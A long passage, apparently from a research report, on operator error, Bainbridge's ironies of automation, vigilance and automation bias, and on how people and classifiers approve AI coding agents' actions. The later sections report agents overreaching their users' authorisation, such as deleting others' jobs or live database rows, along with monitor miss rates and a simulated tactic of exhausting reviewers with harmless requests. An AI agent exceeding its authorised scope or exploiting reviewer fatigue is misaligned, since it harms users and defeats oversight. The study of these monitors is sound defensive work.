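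All of these figures also depend on what people chose to report. Gray estimated from interviews that Tandem learned of roughly half of all failures, including almost all of those it had caused. At the internet services, the "root cause" that staff entered in their database often contradicted their own notes on the incident, so Oppenheimer and colleagues classified each failure themselves from the notes. Uptime's respondents answered anonymously, which may have made them franker, but nobody can check their answers against outage records.

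### A share is not an error rate

The share of all failures that operators cause, even if measured accurately, would not show how error-prone operators are. That requires dividing the number of errors by the number of chances to make one, such as commands typed or changes made, and none of these studies counted those chances.

Gray came closest to measuring how often operators make mistakes, because the Tandem reports covered a known amount of running time. Administrators made 41 critical mistakes in over 1,300 years of operation, or about one per system every 31 years. Gray wrote that this "amazed" him and concluded that the administrators were very careful and the design tolerated some of their errors. If someone made one risky change to each system every week, there would be 67,600 changes, and about one in 1,650 would be a critical mistake. If they made a change every day, the rate would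 be about one in 11,600. Administrators would account for 42% of failures in either case.

Operators' share of failures also changes when other parts of the system become more or less reliable. *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* (Gray, 1990), a later study of Tandem's customers, attributed 62% of reported outages to software and only 15% to operations. Hardware and its maintenance had become much more reliable in the meantime, which alone would raise the share of every other cause. Removing all hardware and maintenance failures from the 1985 figures would raise software's share from 25% to more than 40%, with no more software failures than before. Operators' share of outages can rise in the same way, even if they make no more errors.

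Changes in the data can have a similar effect. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), the share of breaches in its "miscellaneous errors" pattern fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 8% in 2026. But the total number of breaches had roughly doubled from the 10,626 that SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives for the 2024 edition, so the number in the errors pattern fell by only about a third, from about 2,700 to 1,800. Verizon had meanwhile begun collecting more cases in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns, which add to the total but not to the errors.

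Redundant machines also raise the operators' share of the failures that users notice. At the two services where Oppenheimer and colleagues could examine every component failure, hardware and software failed more often than operators did, but usually another machine took over and users noticed nothing. Operator errors were harder to hide because they often affected a file that all or much of the service relied on.

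Suppose a service has 400 hardware and software failures in a year, of which 5% reach users, and 60 operator errors, of which half do. Users then experience 20 outages from hardware and software and 30 from operators. Operators cause 60% of the outages but only 13% of all the failures and errors. If engineers contained operator errors as well as they contain hardware and software failures, the operators' 30 outages would fall to three, even with the same people making the same errors. A large operator share therefore shows that addressing operator error could prevent many outages, but it is not a reason to replace operators rather than limit the damage from their errors.

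### Failures that operators prevent

The studies count outages, so they mostly leave out the harm that operators prevented. Kuhn thought human intervention was one of the main reasons the telephone network was available more than 99.999% of the time. Staff watched the switches day and night and could usually change the software while it was running. They corrected many failures in under an hour, sometimes just by restarting a switch. Kuhn's table includes the 77 outages that company staff caused, but there is no matching count of outages they prevented or cut short. If they fixed a problem before it affected 30,000 customers, the company did not have to report it.

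Some of the missing data exists in a confidential database run by Uptime, where members share details of abnormal incidents. Most of these are near misses that never became outages, and Donnellan and colleagues leave them out of the analysis. Near misses can also go unrecorded, because an operator who sees a disk filling up and clears some space may not think of it as an incident.

The missing count of prevented failures matters when someone proposes replacing operators. For example, a service might have 100 outages a year, 40 of them caused by operators, who also stop another 300 problems before they become outages. If a machine takes over the whole job, causes only 10 outages and stops 290 of the 300 problems, the service will have 80 outages a year: 10 caused by the machine, 60 from the other existing causes and 10 from problems the machine failed to stop. If it stops only 200, there will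 be 170. Operators caused 40% of the original outages in both cases, so the company could not have used that share to predict which result to expect.

Comparing error rates would be fairer only if people and machines did the same work, and they usually do not. In Kuhn's telephone network, the switches rerouted calls automatically, and people stepped in when the software ran out of alternative routes. Similarly, Azure's engineers had to deal with the virtual machines that automatic recovery did not restore. If people in such systems fail more often than the software, one reason may be that they get the cases the software could not solve.

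## Why are people poor at watching automation and taking over from it?

The best-known answer comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but the resulting system can depend more heavily on the operator's skill.

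### What the designer leaves over

A designer who wants to remove the operator automates every task that a machine can do. The operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers often give little thought to helping the operator do them. At Azure in 2014, operators were left to repair the virtual machines that automatic recovery had failed to restore.

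The operator of such a system still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. When operators ran everything by hand, they practised and kept track of what the system was doing through the easy tasks that the machine now does.

### Fading skills

When experienced plant operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output rises smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that the fine timing needed for a smooth change fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. This person takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

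Software operators rarely need that kind of timing, but they need to diagnose faults, and Bainbridge thought the knowledge required for diagnosis was lost just as easily without use. People easily recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

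A later commentary on the paper, also called *Ironies of automation*, applies its argument to software. One reader objected that operators in computing write the automation themselves and so must understand it. This is a real difference from a chemical plant, and it protects a team as long as the authors stay and remember what they wrote. It is less help to a new colleague who inherits the program, and even the program's author may not have manually done the repair it automates for years.

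Some of the most direct recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

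A fall of six percentage points is large, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been more hurried in the second period, when the centres carried out many more colonoscopies. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got out of the habit of searching the screen as carefully, in which case the habit might come back quickly.

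Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, to practise on a simulator. Software companies do something similar with "game days", when a team rehearses an outage, and chaos experiments, when engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how it and they respond. But teams can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies.

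Written procedures can't cover every case either, and managers expect the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge observed that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work if people did not adapt their actions to the circumstances, even though engineers tend to treat that variation as a liability.

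This practice costs the most for reliable systems, where it seems least necessary. Operators learn from their ordinary work when a system has problems every day, but if it needs help only once a year, the company has to pay for nearly all of their experience. Boredom is also a problem. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

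### Taking over without knowing the state

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the system is doing when taking over. Bainbridge reported that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used this time to form predictions and plans, such as which tank would fill next and what they would do about it, which are more useful in a crisis than a list of current readings. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. by an alert has no such predictions or plans and must make the first few decisions with very little information.

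The crew of Air France flight 447 had a few minutes to respond when the autopilot disconnected on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air-accident investigators, the autopilot disconnected after ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the speed readings became inconsistent. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to take over.

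One of the two pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed, and within about a minute it had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The fault that started the trouble lasted less than a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to make sense of a situation the other two could not explain.

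The stall warning then became misleading. As the aircraft fell, the measured airspeed dropped so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

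Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The autopilot normally did the flying at high altitude, and the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand there or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. But other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, so it was possible to take over successfully. The design of the warning made this takeover harder, and more practice might not have been enough.

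One way to keep operators ready to take over is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested this idea in a simulated control task. Operators did best in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but they recovered less well when it failed.

Automation does not always leave people less prepared. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the environment was abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling it. They planned more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to steer and could think. Whether operators stay ahead of events seems to depend on how they use the time that automation frees up.

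### Watching for rare signals

Someone or something has to notice a failure before anyone can take over. During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft watched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, and they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies.

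Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that jumped once a second and report whenever it jumped twice as far. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or one jump in 150, during watches that usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern, now called the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch.

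Bainbridge went too far in concluding from this research that nobody can watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to slightly over 50% in the other two. These people still caught at least half the signals after more than an hour, but they had about 30 signals an hour to look for. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer, and an operator may wait months for a serious fault.

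It is also uncertain how well the results of Mackworth's clock test apply to watching a screen full of graphs. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, described in the National Academies chapter, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. Jerison, by contrast, gave people three displays and found that performance began to fall with the first signal. The length of the watch may matter less in a control room than in the clock test, but neither result suggests that people would catch every signal.

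Researchers also disagree about what declines. An observer may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and F is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A higher d′ means the observer is better at telling signals from non-signals, and a higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

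Suppose an observer starts a watch by reporting 84% of signals and 2.3% of non-signals, so d′ is 1 − (−2) = 3 and c is 0.5. An hour later the observer reports 50% of signals and 0.13% of non-signals, so d′ is 0 − (−3), which is still 3, but c has risen to 1.5. The observer now misses about three times as many signals but is no worse at telling them from non-signals.

Reviews in the 1970s concluded that this kind of reluctance explained most of the decrement. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that discrimination fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues challenged such findings in 2016, arguing that many tests are so easy that people make almost no false reports. If F is already close to zero, it can't fall much, so growing reluctance shows up only as a fall in H, which looks like a loss of discrimination. Other researchers replied that Thomson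 and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence. People may also stop looking for a while. When Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large experiment with a method that allowed for such lapses, the lapses accounted for the apparent loss of discrimination.

Part of the reluctance may be reasonable. Craig examined 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people at first expect too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An operator who has seen a hundred harmless spikes in a graph has good reason to doubt that the next one matters.

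Urging people to concentrate had no effect in Mackworth's experiments, but a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance. Employers can easily provide breaks, but regular feedback requires regular signals to detect. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to create these signals, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

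### Alarms and base rates

If people can't watch reliably for rare faults, a machine has to watch and alert them. Bainbridge thought this unavoidable, but asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. At GitLab, nobody noticed that the backup warnings weren't getting through. One traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down the readings at regular intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

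A working alarm has a different problem when real incidents are rare. Suppose a program checks a system repeatedly, one check in 100,000 coincides with a real incident, and the alarm always detects it. Suppose also that the alarm wrongly goes off in one of every 1,000 checks when nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there will be one true alarm and about 100 false ones. As a formula, the probability that an alarm is real is

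p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the base rate of incidents, h is the share of incidents that the alarm detects and f is its false-alarm rate. With p = 0.00001, h = 1 and f = 0.001, the answer is just under 1%, even though the alarm is right in 99.9% of checks.

If the program makes one check per second, it will produce about 86 false alarms a day, with a real incident about every 28 hours. Investigating the false alarms at ten minutes each would take more than 14 hours a day.

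Making the alarm less sensitive reduces the work but misses more incidents. The theory that describes human observers also applies to this trade-off. Take an alarm with a d′ of 4, which is better than the observer in the earlier example. If engineers set it to give one false alarm in 1,000 checks, it detects about 82% of incidents. If they set it to give one in 100,000, so that false alarms are about as common as incidents, it detects about 40%. To reduce both false alarms and missed incidents, they need a better signal, such as the result of a test purchase.

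In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named false alarms as a common reason people neglect or switch off automation. They also found that designers often choose the balance between misses and false alarms without considering how rare the real event is. If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, an operator who ignores one is making a reasonable bet, but may ignore the real alarm too because it looks like the others.

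Security operations centres, where teams watch an organisation's networks for attacks, face this problem every day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 security practitioners about their alarms. Most of the alarms practitioners counted as false had a "benign trigger", meaning that the software had correctly detected an event that was legitimate. For example, an administrator who copies many files at night can look just like a thief. The interviews did not measure how often this happens, but they suggest that more accurate detection alone would not remove the burden, because someone would still have to know what the organisation's staff are supposed to be doing.

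### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Many operators watch automation while doing other work, and they may check it too little because it has usually been right. Researchers call this automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it with 40 people in a simple flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Over four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

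The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. In separate trials where monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures efficiently however reliable the system was. So people in this experiment missed failures mainly because they were paying attention to other tasks. Giving an operator fewer other tasks might help, although a person who only monitors for hours is then subject to the vigilance decrement.

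Automation bias can also lead people to follow a machine's advice, or fail to act when it gives none, despite other evidence in front of them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Eighty students each flew eight short trials, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons when they passed a point on a map or when a gauge went into the red (Skitka, *Automation*, a report to NASA).

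Half of the students had the aid. It was right about 88 of the 100 events, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

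The 1999 paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the task as a whole. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the first row from the last:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
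| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gained about 11 correct responses and lost about six. At those rates, the aid would stop being worth having once it failed on about a fifth of events. That calculation treats every event as equally important, but if the aid handles the routine events and fails on the dangerous ones, a much lower failure rate could make people worse off.

On average, the students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%, so too much trust in it doesn't seem to explain their errors. Their steering was no better than that of the students without the aid, and they found the task just as hard, so they didn't seem to be saving their attention for something more useful. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors, which suggests that people can believe a machine is unreliable and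 still wait for its alerts.

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps partly because the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent, possibly because silence gave them nothing to check.

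Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Skitka's result suggests that training can still help, because it did reduce one kind of error. But telling staff to be more careful is one of the weaker remedies for such errors.

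### Checking a computer that decides better

The last step in Bainbridge's argument applies even to an alert expert. Companies often install a computer because it makes decisions faster, uses more factors and applies criteria more exactly than a person. They then ask a person to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The person can't repeat the calculation in time, and if the person and the computer disagree, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the human judgement that the company already thought inadequate.

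That is right if checking means making the whole decision again, but some decisions are much easier to check than to make. For example, it is hard to find the best way to spread traffic over thousands of network links, but another program can easily add up the loads to confirm that no link will exceed its capacity. Bainbridge allowed for something like this when she said that an operator could still judge whether a decision was "acceptable". But a check can only show that a decision meets the requirements someone thought to list. The Azure engineers could have confirmed that their new code reduced the load on the processors without learning that it would put some machines into an infinite loop.

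Automation can also hide evidence the person needs. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings look normal until it can no longer do so. In software, a program that adds servers whenever a service slows down may conceal a memory leak until no servers are left to add. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to report unusual movements and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. Where people have to follow the computer's reasoning, she thought it should make decisions using methods and at a pace they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

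That gives up some of the advantage of having the computer, and careful checking can remove the rest. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. A person who must approve each command that an AI agent proposes can end up doing the same double work, or can avoid it by clicking "approve" without checking.

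## What happens when people must approve what AI agents do?

People approve nearly every action, often without reading it closely, and in one large experiment they approved most of the dangerous ones. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. These agents also delete files, change databases and alter live systems, so a programmer who approves their commands is doing part of an operator's job.

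### What a reviewer needs to know

A coding agent works until it needs to take an action that its settings do not allow without approval, such as running a command or changing a file. The program then pauses and asks the user, who can approve the action once, approve it and all similar actions from then on, or refuse it. If the user refuses, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task. This arrangement is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

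Judging even a short command can take a lot of knowledge. Claude Code is a coding agent built on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user told it to "cancel my job". The agent searched a list of jobs on a shared group of machines, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer could tell from the command's text what it does, but would need other information to know which job it would delete, whose job that is, whether the user meant that one, and whether anyone could restore it.

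Approval prompts seldom give users all the information they need to judge a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Products show more for some decisions, such as a before-and-after comparison when the agent wants to edit a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The same paper examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that did not show how the action would affect the files.

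### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action. Instead, an AI model called a classifier would allow or block each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supported the change with an experiment on how well people review commands.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

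The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. This decline in a reviewer's care as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. It resembles the vigilance decrement, but even at the start the testers caught a much smaller share than the people who watched Mackworth's clock. About five in six missed the command even when fresh, so shorter sessions would have prevented only a small part of the misses.

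Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor decided when to show the command, and the testers who had got through 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That alone does not show carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. Still, the gap suggests that people do reject proposals when they are able to judge them.

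Many users let agents act without asking for approval each time. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Many of these permissions were broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

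### How the classifier decides

Claude Code allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as reading files and making edits inside the project, which the user can review later. The classifier examines most other actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can only overturn blocks, because it reviews only the actions that the first one blocked.

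In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and for 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than its user had authorised:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

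In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands because these might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier may be unable to tell where the agent got a job number or whose job it is.

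After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to take over under poor conditions, because they may not have been following the work and the agent has repeatedly tried things it was not allowed to do.

### Obvious danger and unclear permission

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in an announcement promoting the classifier. The testers also had no stake in the code. They could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved in a test environment would do real damage, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. However, a clearly dangerous command should be among the easiest to spot, so people may do even worse with subtler ones.

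The classifier also does worse when the danger is less obvious. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents carried out 128 operating tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about which jobs or files the user meant. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted targets, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions.

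Most of these errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's commands. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's files when the user had never said to delete only their own. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of whose files the agent could touch, in which environment and for which component. On the same recorded actions, this cut the three reviewers' miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statement, none proposed an out-of-scope action, so giving it to the agents prevented more errors than giving it to the reviewers. However, the researchers took the statements from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably leave things out.

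A person who wrote the vague request has an advantage over the classifier because they know whose files they meant. This helps only if the approval prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete. The testers in Anthropic's experiment lacked this advantage because the project was not theirs.

People did much better in an experiment that gave them plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped.

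Besides the plain language, another difference was that participants had only 18 actions to judge, and more than a third were overreach, so they often had reason to refuse. Not every approval was a failure to notice overreach. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

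Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had an AI model grade the harm in each one. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The users had real stakes this time, but they chose which method to use, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or habits. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they do not show how often either method leads to harm in general.

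Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its March account called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who was already checking every action carefully. The experiment that found a detection rate of 13.6% tested people clicking through a stream of mostly routine requests. It does not show how well an engineer who knows the system would do when deliberately checking one risky change. The engineer must also remember to ask for that check, because by 12 November 2026 the classifier was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

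### How developers oversee agents at work

Approving commands is only a small part of how programmers keep control of agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work, and found four forms of oversight:

- **Control in advance:** setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it must never delete.
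- **Joint planning:** drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces.
- **Monitoring during the work:** reading the agent's log or reasoning and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards:** reading the finished code, running it and testing it.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely watched an agent while it was running. One reason may be that they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they noticed an agent going wrong, they often relied on an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run.

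Reviewing the finished work was hard because the developers had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size in code an agent had produced. Another said that every correction meant reviewing everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

The reviewers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed the code or the agent's own summary for anything odd. When they did not know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it.

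Many also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but tests detect only the faults someone thought to test for. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The hard part of the review would then be deciding what the software must do.

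Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so careful reading has probably become harder. The study can show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how much damage they do.

A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found that developers who read code carefully do not necessarily read commands carefully. It covered 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

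Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and grow more careless. All of these figures are self-reported.

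Experienced users are more likely to stop approving individual actions, but they also interrupt the agent more often. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its products. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of turns to 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes people who let the agent run and step in when something looks unusual, while The Decoder stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but remained below 10%.

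Interrupting an agent is also different from catching a dangerous command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason for interrupting, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had interrupted because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users may be good at noticing that the work is going wrong but still miss a single bad command, which can do damage before they can react.

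### When more requests make a system less safe

If reviewers get tired, sending them more requests may let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. An AI model gave each of 125 proposed actions a risk score, and any action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stopped a dangerous action was

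r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

With that capacity, 42% of dangerous actions got through when only the riskiest 64% of all actions went to the reviewer, and 57% got through when every action did. Setting the risk threshold for review too high lets dangerous actions skip review, but setting it too low exhausts the reviewer, so the safest threshold is in between.

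Harmless requests cause the problem because they use up the reviewer's attention without preventing anything. If every request were dangerous, sending more could only help, because even an exhausted reviewer in the model stops a fifth of them.

An attacker could exploit this by placing 50 harmless actions before a malicious one. In one version of the simulation, 88% of harmless actions go to the reviewer, so 44 arrive before the malicious one. By then, the reviewer's chance of stopping it has dropped to 60%. If only 26% of harmless actions go to the reviewer, 13 arrive first, and the reviewer is still fresh enough to stop the attack.

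Turan did not test any people, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the numbers. Its testers stopped only about 17% when fresh, while the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a half-hour break restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. A person should have seen 83 of Turan's 125 actions. Real agents propose far fewer such actions, so a real reviewer would spend even more of their attention on harmless requests.

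### Designs that support the reviewer

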